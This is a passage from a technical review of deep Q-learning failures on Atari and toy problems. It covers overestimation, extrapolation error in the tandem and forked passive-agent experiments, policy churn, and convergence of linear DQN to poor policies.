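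In some clear exceptions, plain Q-learning produced estimates of around 1,000, but the agent still played reasonably well. The researchers inferred that these networks had roughly preserved the ranking of the actions, which is all that greedy play depends on. They didn't check the rankings directly, but it is hard to see how else an agent could play well with such estimates. Larger networks were another exception, because they improved the scores while making Q-learning less stable.

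The best of the 336 settings used plain Q-learning, the target most prone to soft divergence, with ten-step returns, the second-largest network and uniform replay. Its normalised score in the median game was about 75%. The best early performance evidently did not require correcting the maximisation bias once longer returns had made the estimates less dependent on bootstrapping.

This doesn't mean that plain Q-learning is the best target in general. The researchers picked the winner from hundreds of settings with three runs each, so its lead over close rivals may be due to luck. Short runs also favour methods that learn quickly. Plain Q-learning can use new information in its targets at once, whereas the versions with a target network have to wait for the next copy.

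The correlation with scores has a similar weakness, because the settings differ in ways that affect scores directly. With ten-step returns, a single update carries information about a reward back ten steps. This should speed up learning even if the estimates are no more accurate, so part of the link between stable estimates and good scores may reflect faster learning. Comparing several runs of one setting on one game would avoid this problem, because the runs would differ only by chance.

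Graphs of early training in Alien and Ms. Pac-Man also show high value estimates alongside low returns. As with the Asterix curves from the Double DQN experiment, either the estimates or the play could have gone wrong first.

The runs were also too short to show whether the policy would be permanently worse. In Breakout, the winning setting averaged only 25.7 points, while DQN reached 401 in a full run. The runs also ended at about the point where DQN's decline in Asterix began in the Averaged-DQN experiment. Hessel's graphs of the blow-ups cover only the first 3.5 million frames. The early spikes and the late collapse both involve estimates that are far too high, but they may have different causes.

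### Where else the errors come from

If the maximum is only one contributor, the way in which the network generalises is an obvious candidate for another. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out how one small update changes all the action values at once. Writing the values as a list $Q$, and the targets for every state and action as $\mathcal{T}Q$, they found that

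$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha\, K D\,(\mathcal{T}Q - Q).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $D$ contains the share of each state and action in the training data, and $K$ measures how much an update to one value moves each of the others. The three parts of the triad appear as $K$ (function approximation), $D$ (off-policy data) and $\mathcal{T}$ (bootstrapping). Because they are multiplied together, the effect of each depends on the other two. In the two-state example, an update that raises the first value by 1 also raises the second by 2 because of $K$.

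For the case where $K$ stays constant, Achiam and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees stable learning. Each value's own update must affect it much more than the updates to all other values combined, with each effect weighted by the updated value's share of the data. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the combined effect of the other updates can be at most 1/199 of the effect of the value's own update. They call this condition extremely restrictive, and a network can violate it without diverging, but it shows that a high discount factor leaves little room for harmful generalisation.

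They also describe how gaps in the data can start a feedback loop. If the estimates for actions missing from the buffer drift upwards and bootstrapping passes the excess on, a network that generalises too broadly then pushes those estimates up again. The maximum can make this worse by selecting the missing action whose estimate has drifted furthest, but the drift doesn't depend on it.

To test the role of generalisation, they built an algorithm that cancels most of the spillover within each batch of training data. It had no target network and no correction for maximisation bias. On five simulated robot tasks, it learned stably and performed about as well as two leading algorithms, better on some tasks and worse on others. It occasionally diverged when the network used ReLU units, the type in the Atari networks. A lower learning rate fixed this but made performance worse. Controlling generalisation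 can therefore largely prevent divergence without lowering the targets, at least on tasks of this kind.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, studied sources of error in eight small problems whose optimal values they could compute. They replaced parts of the learning process with exact calculations, then put the approximations back in turn. The estimates diverged in only 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation. Too few samples did much more harm, because the network overfitted to them and learned worse policies.

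Two results from Fu and colleagues seem to contradict the Atari study. The first, that moving targets did little harm, is compatible with the large benefit of a target network on Atari. When Fu and colleagues made the targets change more slowly, learning usually became slower and the final policy no better, except with the two smallest networks. Their algorithm fits the network to a fixed set of targets in each round, so it always has the equivalent of a target network. They varied how far the targets moved between rounds, whereas plain Q-learning on Atari changes its targets during the fitting.

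The second is that larger networks came closer to the optimal values, whereas on Atari they made plain Q-learning less stable. In their experiments on network size, Fu and colleagues removed sampling error by training on every state and action with exact targets. On Atari, a large network can fit sampling noise and has to guess values where data is missing. Larger networks performed better in both studies.

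*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) also suggests that the network contributes to the problem. It examined agents that make many updates for each step of experience, which can make value estimates diverge too. Standard corrections for overestimation, such as taking the lower of two independent estimates, were not enough to prevent this. When the researchers trained agents very heavily on their earliest data, rescaling the output of the network's last hidden layer to a fixed length stopped the divergence. Only the final layer could then change the overall size of the values.

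## Training a second agent on the first agent's data

Changing DQN's target can change how the agent plays, and therefore the data it learns from, so the earlier comparisons could not fully separate the effect of the target from the effect of the data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) held the data fixed by training a second agent on the first agent's experience. The second agent usually played far worse than the first, even when the researchers corrected its targets and its overestimation disappeared.

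### The tandem design

The idea comes from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked pairs of kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved. Only the kittens in control developed adequate vision.

In the Atari version, an active agent plays and learns as usual. A passive agent starts with different random weights and trains on the same batches of transitions in the same order, but adds none of its own. It plays only in the tests after each of the 200 rounds of training and doesn't learn from those games. Both are Double DQN agents, so their targets already have less maximisation bias than DQN's.

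Ostrovski and colleagues ran this comparison on 57 games with three runs each. Most of their detailed experiments used four games and at least five runs. Such agents largely master two of these games, Breakout and Pong, while Seaquest and Space Invaders are harder. They called the passive agent's failure the "tandem effect". It also appeared in small control tasks, in simplified versions of Atari games, and with R2D2, a larger agent whose network has a memory. Switching to the Adam optimiser improved both agents but did not close the gap. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) reports the same result on Atari, where the passive agent did catastrophically worse in most cases.

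The passive agent's network must be capable of playing well, because the active agent uses the same architecture and succeeds. Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training does not explain its failure either.

### Errors about actions the data rarely contains

The two networks usually gave similar values to the active agent's preferred action, but agreed less about the others. Halfway through training, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states, on average across the 57 games. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because several actions often have much the same effect. Two successful agents trained separately might also disagree often, so the figure does not measure how much damage the disagreement does.

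The networks have little evidence about actions the active agent rarely takes. Suppose a game has four actions and the active agent makes 1% of its moves at random. In 10,000 visits to similar states where it prefers "left", it takes "left" about 9,925 times and each of the other actions about 25 times. The passive network must estimate the values of those other actions largely from what it has learned in other states.

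In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term "extrapolation error" for the mistakes in value estimates that result from training on another agent's data. The error can arise when the data doesn't include an action at all, or when the few samples of an action misrepresent what usually follows it. Even when there are enough samples, training gives little weight to actions that make up a small share of the data, so estimates of their value can still be poor.

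These errors can be positive or negative, but a greedy agent acts on the ones that make an action look best. If "left" is worth 5 and "right" is worth 4, the agent wrongly chooses "right" when

$$\text{error(right)} - \text{error(left)} > 1.$$

The data covers "left" well, so the error in the network's estimate for "left" is probably close to zero. In that case, the network mistakenly chooses "right" only if it overestimates the value of "right" by more than 1. An agent can therefore play badly because it overestimates a few rare actions, even if its estimates are accurate on average and taking a maximum has not inflated its targets.

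One wrong move can lead to others by taking the tandem agent to states that the active agent seldom visited. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) observed this in a maze in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. The median location on the active agent's final path had 650 visits in the training data, compared with 37 on the path of the tandem agent, which never reached the goal. The experiment illustrates how small errors can compound, but it does not measure errors in Q-learning, because it used DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model of its environment.

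Fujimoto and colleagues had already run a similar test with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents learned at the same time from the same data, which only one of them collected. The other agent performed worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the collecting agent's stayed stable. The test did not establish whether the divergence caused the worse performance.

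### Giving both agents the same targets

In about 12 of the 57 Atari games, the passive network strongly overestimated some action values, and the overestimation grew during training. The network's targets came from its own estimates, so the errors could have compounded. To test whether this explained the poor play, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced parts of the passive agent's target with the active agent's.

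With two agents, either one's online network can choose the next action in Double DQN's target, and either one's target network can value it:

| Whose online network chooses the next action | Whose target network values it | Passive agent's estimates, compared with the active agent's |
|---|---|---|
| passive | passive | too high |
| passive | active | about the same |
| active | passive | too low |
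| active | active | about the same |

In the last case, the passive agent's target is

$$r + \gamma\,\bar Q_A\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big),$$

where $Q_A$ is the active agent's online network and $\bar Q_A$ is its target network. Both agents then train towards identical numbers on identical transitions. The passive network's overestimation disappeared, yet the agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. None of the replacements closed more than a small part of the performance gap. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it.

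Identical targets can produce different policies because each target applies only to the action in the stored transition. In the example with four actions, more than 99% of the targets are for "left". A network can fit those targets almost perfectly and still estimate the value of "right" as 5.2 when its true value is 4.

The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active network, but it may still have overestimated the return its own greedy policy could get, because bad play lowers that return even if the estimates don't change. The test therefore rules out generally inflated values as the main reason the passive agent failed, but not overestimation of particular actions.

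In another experiment, the researchers trained the passive network to copy all of the active network's outputs, including those for actions the active agent had not taken, instead of using rewards and bootstrapped targets. The gap shrank greatly, and in some games it closed completely. This is good evidence that missing information about untried actions caused much of the failure.

### A good policy that decays on its own data

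The tandem agents start with different weights, so the passive agent might fail because the data suits a different network. The forked design removes this difference. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one Double DQN agent normally for part of the run, then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to learn from the original's data.

At the fork, the copy has the same weights as the agent that supplies its data, and the data is what the copy would have collected itself. Its scores still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The passive agent therefore has difficulty learning a good policy and also can't keep one it already has.

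In a second version, the researchers froze the replay buffer at the fork, so the copy kept training on the same million transitions. Its scores fell more slowly but still collapsed. The buffer held transitions from many slightly different policies, so it probably covered more alternative actions than unlimited games from a single frozen policy did.

Another experiment combined varied policies with an unlimited supply of data. After the fork, the original agent repeatedly trained for one round and then returned to its earlier weights. The copy did better with this data than with data from a single frozen policy, but not clearly better than with the frozen buffer.

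The copy soon stops matching the policy that supplies its data. One reason is that its greedy actions keep changing rapidly even in the forked setting, as Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*.

### Removing the maximum from the targets

Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the forked experiment with two other learning methods to check whether the maximum in Q-learning's target was to blame. Sarsa bootstraps from the action that the data-supplying agent took next. Monte Carlo regression trains the network to predict the discounted return that followed each action. It uses neither a maximum nor bootstrapping, so the deadly triad can't explain a failure with this method.

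Performance collapsed with both methods, as badly as in the other forked experiments. The regression result is cleaner because, as the researchers point out, Sarsa can still have an overestimation bias when evaluating a mostly greedy policy.

The network's error in predicting the frozen agent's returns fell, while the policy that followed from its estimates got much worse. A standard result in reinforcement learning guarantees that acting greedily on the exact action values of the frozen policy does at least as well as that policy. The decline must therefore come from errors in the estimates, and the largest errors are probably in the values of actions that the frozen agent rarely took. These errors have little effect on the average prediction error, but a single overestimated value can make a greedy agent choose a worse action.

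The copied network may have become too specialised in choosing actions to be a good starting point for predicting returns, so Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the regression with fresh random weights. The new network also predicted the returns well, but it never played better than random.

Regression removes the maximum from the targets, but the agent still chooses the action with the highest estimate when it plays. It can therefore choose an overvalued action without passing the excess value back to earlier states. The experiment thus separates the harm noisy estimates do by leading the agent to choose bad actions from the harm they do by inflating the targets.

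The maximum may still make the collapse worse. "An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL" repeated the forked experiment, making the copy after 50 million frames. Scores fell with both Monte Carlo regression and a method similar to Sarsa, neither of which uses the maximum, but in most games they fell less than with Q-learning. Ostrovski and colleagues, by contrast, reported that the collapse was equally severe without the maximum.

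*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Sarsa-like method, which estimates the value of the policy that collected the data and chooses actions greedily only when the agent plays after training. On fixed Atari datasets, the full method reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude and outperformed other methods that learn without further play. It also trains the network to rank actions from successful episodes above the alternatives, so this result does not isolate the effect of removing the maximum.

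### More varied data and less flexible networks

If missing information about alternative actions is the problem, more random moves in the data should help. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent's score, as a fraction of the active agent's, rose when the active agent explored more and fell when it explored less. Random moves can also make the active agent play worse, so the relative improvement is partly due to the active agent's lower score. The forked version avoids this problem because the frozen agent has already finished learning, and more random moves in the data still helped the copy keep its original performance.

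Sticky actions had no substantial effect on the gap, probably because they don't add new choices to the data.

In most cases, enlarging the passive agent's replay buffer delayed its decline without preventing it. The active agent still sampled from its latest million transitions, while the passive agent could also use older ones.

Agents can learn well from another agent's data when there is enough of it. For *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) saved all 50 million transitions from DQN's training on each of 60 Atari games and trained new agents on them without further play. On a scale where random play is 0% and the fully trained original DQN is 100%, a new DQN with the original settings reached a median of 83.4% and beat the original in 17 games. With the Adam optimiser, the median rose to 111.9% and the new agent beat the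 original in 41 games.

Ostrovski and colleagues think the amount of data explains why these results differ from their own. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much it matters on five games, using two stronger variants of DQN. With a random tenth of the data, or five million transitions, both variants performed about as well as the original DQN in most of the games. With 1%, or 500,000 transitions, they did much worse. These samples came from every stage of training, so they were more varied than a buffer that holds only the latest million transitions.

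Agarwal and colleagues also scored their agents in a way that hides some of the decay. They reported each agent's best performance, even though they found that scores eventually fell with further training. In effect, they used test games to decide when to stop training, which an agent with no access to the game could not do. Their results show that a large, varied dataset can produce a good policy, but not that the policy will stay good if training continues.

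The network's flexibility also affects how well the passive agent plays. Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent share the first few of the active network's five layers and trained only the rest separately. The more layers the two agents shared, the better the passive agent played, and it matched the active agent when only the output layer was separate. In the forked version, freezing everything except the output layer also greatly reduced the decline, but freezing fewer layers made little difference.

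These results fit the idea that a flexible network extrapolates badly where it has little data. The evidence is indirect, because the shared layers also contain what the active agent learned by acting on its own estimates. On small control tasks, the gap was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones, so flexibility depends on more than the number of weights.

### How an agent corrects its own overestimates

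The active network must also estimate the values of actions it has rarely tried, but the active agent soon tries any action that it overvalues. Suppose it correctly values "left" at 5 but values "right" at 5.2, when "right" is worth only 4. It takes "right" and gets a target of about 4. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls to 5.08 after one update and 4.97 after two, and the agent goes back to "left". The passive agent could make the same mistake and keep it, because it never learns from taking "right" itself.

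This process is called self-correction or corrective feedback. It works better for overestimates than for underestimates, because a greedy agent doesn't try an action that looks worse than it is. Correcting an underestimate usually requires exploration.

To measure how much self-correction the passive agent needed, Ostrovski and colleagues let it play and mixed its own transitions with the active agent's data. The performance gap shrank substantially when the passive agent's own play supplied 10% to 20% of the training data, or about three to six transitions in a batch of 32, and disappeared at 50%. Such a small share probably helps so much because the agent's own play concentrates on the actions it currently overvalues.

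Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit across 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. Their passive agents matched the active agent's performance after additional interaction equal to about 6% of the original data. They gathered the extra data adaptively, guided by the error in the agent's model of the environment, so the percentage isn't directly comparable with the Atari result.

Self-correction is limited because new experience moves an estimate towards a target that may itself be too high. The earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one followed by 18 noisy estimates is an example.

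*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) studies how learning can fail even when an agent uses its own data. Its example is a tree of seven states, with two actions in each state and rewards only at the ends of the branches. Every episode starts at the root, so the agent updates the root much more often than any end state. The root's targets therefore depend on values that may still be wrong. Because the network treats some states as similar, updates based on these wrong values can also spoil estimates that were correct.

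They tested this in small problems whose optimal values they could calculate. They gave the algorithm every possible transition but weighted each by how often the current policy would visit it. The value error fell quickly at first, then settled well above zero, and the policy stayed sub-optimal even though the network could represent the optimal values. This failure was less common with a replay buffer of data from past policies, but learning could still be unstable. An agent's own data can therefore keep its policy sub-optimal, although DQN's replay buffer should make that less likely.

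Kumar and colleagues also proved that, for one family of problems with $2^H$ states, the required number of rounds of learning grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$, even when every transition is available. At $\gamma = 0.99$, however, this factor is only 1.2 for a problem with about a million states, so the experiments are stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem.

### What carries over to online DQN

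An ordinary DQN agent also learns from actions chosen by older policies, which remain in its replay buffer. The current policy may prefer an action that none of those policies took in a particular state. The target then depends on an extrapolated value, which the agent can correct once it reaches a similar state and tries the action.

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in an agent learning to control a simulated dog from data it collected itself. They set aside 5% of its transitions, reset the simulator to the states in those transitions and tried the action that the current policy would choose. Errors in the value estimates were largest for these actions, smaller for the held-out actions and smallest for the training data. More updates per step of experience increased the overestimation, and severe early overestimation took a long time to fade, even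 with new data arriving.

The dog agent's learning became stable when simulated transitions that used the current policy's actions replaced 5% of each batch. The agent already took the lower of two value estimates, a standard correction for overestimation, but extrapolation error remained a problem. DQN is probably less exposed to this error because it updates once every four steps, while the dog agent updated at least once per step. The dog task also has continuous actions, which are harder to cover with data than a few joystick moves.

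In about a dozen games in the tandem experiments, the passive agent strongly overestimated values compared with an active agent that used the same learning rule and the same batches. The amount of overestimation must therefore depend on how well the data matches the agent's policy, as well as on how the agent calculates its targets. This makes it more plausible that, in some of the Atari graphs that show overestimation, a change in the policy came first and raised the estimates.

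Ostrovski and colleagues go further and conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. In their view, an agent needs some of its own experience to keep the network from exploiting gaps in the data. Online DQN gets that experience, so the collapse in the forked experiments does not imply that online DQN will collapse too.

DQN nevertheless collapsed in the Asterix experiments while collecting its own data. Double DQN prevented the collapse by changing the target, but giving the passive agent better targets barely improved its play, so the two failures probably had different main causes. The tandem results show that an agent can play badly without maximisation bias, but they do not show that the bias was harmless in Asterix. Self-correction could have failed there because DQN's targets were inflated.

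The tandem design could test this more directly. Ostrovski and colleagues used it to compare learning rules by training QR-DQN, a variant that estimates a distribution of returns, on data from an active Double DQN agent. QR-DQN matched the active agent in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but did badly in the other two games. Training one passive agent with DQN's target and another with Double DQN's target on the same Asterix data would show how much the maximum raises the estimates when neither agent can influence the data. Then giving each agent an equal amount of its own data would show whether self-correction can remove the difference.

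## Greedy policies that keep changing or settle on a bad choice

DQN's training data depends on its greedy policy, which changes far more quickly than most researchers had assumed. Schaul and colleagues found that a single update to the network changes the highest-valued action in about a tenth of all states, and they named this "policy churn". Theoretical studies of simpler algorithms show that, even without maximisation bias, an agent can alternate between poor policies forever or settle on one of them.

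### How often the greedy action changes

To measure churn, Schaul and colleagues compare the policy before an update, $\pi$, with the policy after it, $\pi'$:

$$\overline{W}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\big|\Big].$$

When both policies are greedy, the quantity in the outer brackets is 1 if the greedy action in a state has changed and 0 otherwise, so $\overline{W}$ is the fraction of states whose greedy action has changed. The researchers took states from the replay buffer and compared the online network with the target network when the target network was exactly one update behind.

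For Double DQN, each update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states, averaged over 15 Atari games. The average was about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory, even though R2D2 uses a different optimiser and learns from 2,560 time steps per update instead of 32. Schaul and colleagues had also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was roughly one.

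A full run of 200 million frames contains about 12.5 million updates, so at this rate the greedy action in an average state changes more than a million times. By comparison, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times before it converged.

Most of these changes can't be improvements. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states at every update after the agent had reached nearly perfect play. Many of the changes are probably harmless, because a Pong player has plenty of time to move the paddle while the ball is travelling away, and going up then left often leads to the same place as going left then up. Schaul and colleagues note that many different policies can therefore earn the same return. However, the researchers knew which joystick actions were equivalent in each game, and most of the switches were between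 actions that were not equivalent.

### What drives the changes

The most obvious possible causes of churn are the agent's shifting data and its moving targets. Schaul and colleagues tested both by training Double DQN normally for 50 million frames in each of five games and then holding parts of the process fixed. Churn stayed high in the forked tandem setting, where a frozen copy of the agent supplies all the data. It also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns that the frozen agent obtained. Those returns involve no maximum, so the maximisation bias can't be the main cause of churn either.

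Churn fell sharply only when the researchers froze every layer of the network except the last, which makes the approximator linear. Deeper networks had more churn than shallow ones. The pattern was similar in Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly. Exact value iteration, which computes the optimal values from the rules of the game, needed ten steps and changed the action in an average state only 0.09 times in total. The researchers then added ingredients to this method until it approximated DQN, and the neural network was the ingredient most strongly associated with churn.

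They argue that churn needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear network, in which every update can affect every state. DQN has many sources of noise, such as small batches and data in which some actions are rare.

Closely matched action values also make changes more likely. Suppose a network values two actions at 5.00 and 4.98, and an update elsewhere in the game lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.02. The estimates become 4.99 and 5.00, and the greedy action has changed. Advantage learning, a variant of Q-learning, makes this less likely by deliberately widening the gap between the best action and the others. Its target is

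$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - \alpha\Big[\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The bracket is zero for the best action and positive for every other action. If the values are stored in a table, learning leaves the best action's value where it was and multiplies every gap by $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the two estimates would become 5.00 and 4.80, and the same small update would no longer change their order.

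Schaul and colleagues found that advantage learning increased the gaps between action values on Atari and substantially reduced churn. It does this by making some estimates less accurate, such as valuing an action worth 4.98 at 4.80, so keeping the ranking of actions steady is a separate goal from estimating their values accurately.

The maximisation bias is also largest when action values are close together, so churn and overestimation are likely to affect many of the same states. Churn makes Double DQN's targets differ more from DQN's, because the online and target networks prefer different actions in more states.

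### Churn as a form of exploration

An agent that keeps changing its greedy action tries many actions even if it never makes a random move. To find out how much this matters, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN in four ways. They either kept the usual 1% of random moves or removed them after the first 2% of training. In each case, the agent chose its moves with either the online network or the target network, which stayed fixed for 120,000 frames (about half an hour of play) at a time.

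| | Acting with the online network | Acting with the target network |
|---|---|---|
| **1% random moves** | normal performance | sometimes worse |
| **No random moves** | often about as good | collapse in most games |

Removing the random moves alone often did little harm. Removing them and also acting with the target network did far more harm, because the agent then followed one fixed policy for 120,000 frames (half an hour of play) at a time in a nearly deterministic game, and kept seeing much the same situations. The agent was also slower to use what it had learned, but that delay can't explain the collapse, since 120,000 frames is a tiny part of a run.

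However, the agent needs much less churn than it has. In another experiment, the researchers gave the agent a separate network for choosing moves and varied how often they refreshed that network, without changing the target network's schedule. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit of churn, although more frequent refreshes helped further in some games. Agents trained with advantage learning had less churn but also learned successfully without random moves.

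Churn leads the agent to explore mostly actions whose estimated values are already close to the highest, whereas a random move is equally likely to be any action, including a fatal one. The actions that churn promotes include some that the network slightly overestimates, and trying them lets the agent correct those estimates.

This complicates comparisons between DQN and its variants. A change that steadies the value estimates may also reduce exploration, and the two effects can change the score in opposite directions. Schaul and colleagues suspect that researchers have dismissed some good ideas for this reason. None of the comparisons on Asterix measured churn, so its contribution to those results is unknown.

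### Reducing churn inside the network

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, treat churn mainly as a problem. They start from changes in the values, which come before changes in the greedy action. If an update trains the network on the pair $(s,a)$, the estimate for some other pair $(\bar s,\bar a)$ changes by approximately

$$\alpha\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\;\delta,$$

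where $\alpha$ is now the learning rate and $\delta$ is the target minus the estimate for $(s,a)$. The product of the two gradients measures how strongly the network links the two pairs, and it is the same quantity that Achiam and colleagues used in their analysis of divergence. Because the change is proportional to $\delta$, any process that makes the errors larger should also increase churn, and runaway overestimation is one such process.

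The unintended changes alter the estimates, the actions that the targets select and the gradients. This distorts the next update, which causes more unintended changes. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the "chain effect".

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of data at each update and penalizes changes to the network's outputs on that batch. They tested it with several kinds of algorithm, on simulated robots and on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It reduced churn and either sped up learning or improved final performance, and it helped wider and deeper networks learn much better.

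CHAIN's results need not contradict the finding that churn helps exploration. Schaul and colleagues removed almost all churn from the agent's behaviour but left the network's learning as noisy as before. CHAIN reduces the noise in learning and leaves some churn in place, and exploration seems to need only a small part of the churn that DQN produces. However, MinAtar is much simpler than the full Atari games, so these results can't show whether CHAIN would have prevented DQN's collapse in Asterix.

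### Settling on the worse of two paths

Churn continues even in agents that play perfectly, so rapid change alone doesn't make a policy poor. A policy can also be poor because learning always leads back to it. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show this with an example small enough to work out by hand.

The agent chooses left or right once and then follows a fixed path. Rewards are not discounted. The left path passes through states B and D, and the right path through C and E.

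| Path | Reward on entering the first state | Reward on leaving the first state | Reward on leaving the second state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (B, then D) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right (C, then E) | 0 | −1 | +3 | 2 |

Going right is better. The true values, counting only rewards still to come, are 0 for B, −1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. But the approximator must assign the same value, $x$, to B and E, and the same value, $y$, to C and D.

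The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first fits $x$ and $y$ to the true values of the states the current policy visits. It then makes the policy greedy, so the agent goes left if $x \ge y$ and right otherwise.

Suppose the agent starts by going right. It visits C and E, so the fit gives $y = 2$ and $x = 3$. Because B shares its number with E, the left path now looks worth 3, and the agent switches. Going left, it visits B and D, and the fit gives $x = 0$ and $y = -1$. The right path now looks worth −1, so the agent stays on the left path forever and earns 0 instead of 2.

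Exploration doesn't help. If the agent goes right in a fraction $\rho$ of its episodes, the best fit is

$$x = 3\rho, \qquad y = 2\rho - (1-\rho) = 3\rho - 1,$$

and the left path always leads by exactly 1. A replay buffer containing any mixture of the two paths would give the same result. The loss can also be as large as one likes. If the last reward on the right path is $R+1$ instead of 3, that path is worth $R$, but the two numbers become $\rho(R+1)$ and $\rho(R+1)-1$, and the agent still goes left. This is why Young and Sutton describe the final policy as potentially "arbitrarily suboptimal".

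Once the agent has settled on the left path, its estimates for B and D are exactly right, and it doesn't overestimate any state it visits. It stays on that path because it underestimates C, valuing it at −1 when it is worth 2. The usual Atari measurement, which compares average estimates with average returns, would show no discrepancy.

An overestimate did contribute earlier, when the agent switched to the left path because it valued B at 3. The agent then tried that path and corrected the estimate, as self-correction requires. But the same experience lowered the number for D, which the approximator also uses for C, so the better path no longer looked better. Thrun and Schwartz's mechanism for producing a poor policy requires a maximum over noisy estimates, whereas this example has no noise and no maximum in its targets.

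Reordering the rewards changes the outcome. If the left path gives −1 before +1, each policy makes the other look better, and the agent alternates between them forever, which researchers call policy oscillation. If the left path keeps its original order and the right path gives +3 before −1, each policy makes itself look better. The agent ends up on the left path if it initially goes right at most a quarter of the time, and on the right path otherwise.

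Young and Sutton also proved that these resting points remain with bootstrapped targets, provided the approximator can fit each policy's values exactly in the states that policy visits. They found similar failures with neural networks. The example is still contrived, since it forces unrelated states to share a number, and a network with enough capacity and data could learn to tell them apart.

### Three outcomes from the same starting point

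Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, tested a setup closer to DQN. They trained an agent with a replay buffer and a target network on a problem with two states and two actions, but replaced the neural network with a linear function that had two weights. They chose this function so that the weights (1, 0) gave exactly the optimal action values. All three runs shared the same starting weights, which already gave the optimal greedy policy.

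One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to the second-best of the four policies, and the third ended up switching between the two worst. With the numbers that Gopalan and Thoppe give for this problem, the policies have discounted returns from the first state of 2.58, 0.39, −1.34 and −2.38, from best to worst.

To explain this, they divided the possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. While the weights $\theta$ stay in the region of policy $\mathbf{a}$, the data and the targets follow fixed rules, and the average update has the simple form

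$$b_{\mathbf{a}} - A_{\mathbf{a}}\theta.$$

Here $b_{\mathbf{a}}$ depends on the rewards that the policy collects and $A_{\mathbf{a}}$ on the states and actions it visits. The update is zero at $A_{\mathbf{a}}^{-1}b_{\mathbf{a}}$, called the region's landmark. If the landmark lies inside its own region and attracts nearby weights, the weights can settle there even if the policy is poor. If it lies outside, the weights move towards it and cross a boundary, which changes the greedy policy.

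In the oscillating run, the weights got caught between two regions, each with its landmark on the other's side of their shared boundary. Updates in either region therefore pushed the weights back across the boundary. As the step size shrank, the weights settled at a point on the boundary, but the greedy policy kept switching.

In *Does DQN Learn?* (2026), the later version of the paper, Gopalan and Thoppe proved that this description applies to linear DQN with idealised experience replay and a target network. If the weights stay bounded, they must converge to a set that the combined dynamics of these regions allow, such as an attracting landmark or a point on a boundary. The proof also requires shrinking step sizes, enough exploration to keep reaching every state and action, and features that don't duplicate one another. The possible end points don't depend on the length of the replay buffer,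 the refresh rate of the target network or the exact step sizes, so better settings could make a bad end point less likely but couldn't remove it from the possibilities.

They also constructed a problem in which linear DQN always converges to the worst of the four policies. The best policy is worth −0.3 from the first state and the worst is worth −4.4. Solving their equations for the resting point shows how the wrong action stays ahead in that state:

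| Action in the first state | Estimate | Return if the agent takes it once and then follows its greedy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | −4.6 | −2.7 |
| Chosen action | −3.8 | −4.4 |

The agent overestimates the chosen action by about 0.6, so by the usual definition this is a poor policy with overestimated values. But it underestimates the better action by about 2, which is the larger error. Correcting only the chosen action's estimate, to −4.4, would not change the agent's choice, because the better action's estimate would still be lower, at −4.6.

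Double DQN would also stay at this resting point. Its target equals DQN's once the target and online networks have the same weights, so Double DQN can settle at any weights where DQN can.

Gopalan and Thoppe also ran DQN with a neural network on small, randomly generated problems, and it often finished with a worse policy than it started with. This suggests that the failures aren't confined to linear functions. But the problems are far smaller than an Atari game, and a network can fail on them for reasons outside the linear theory.

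### When convergence does not help

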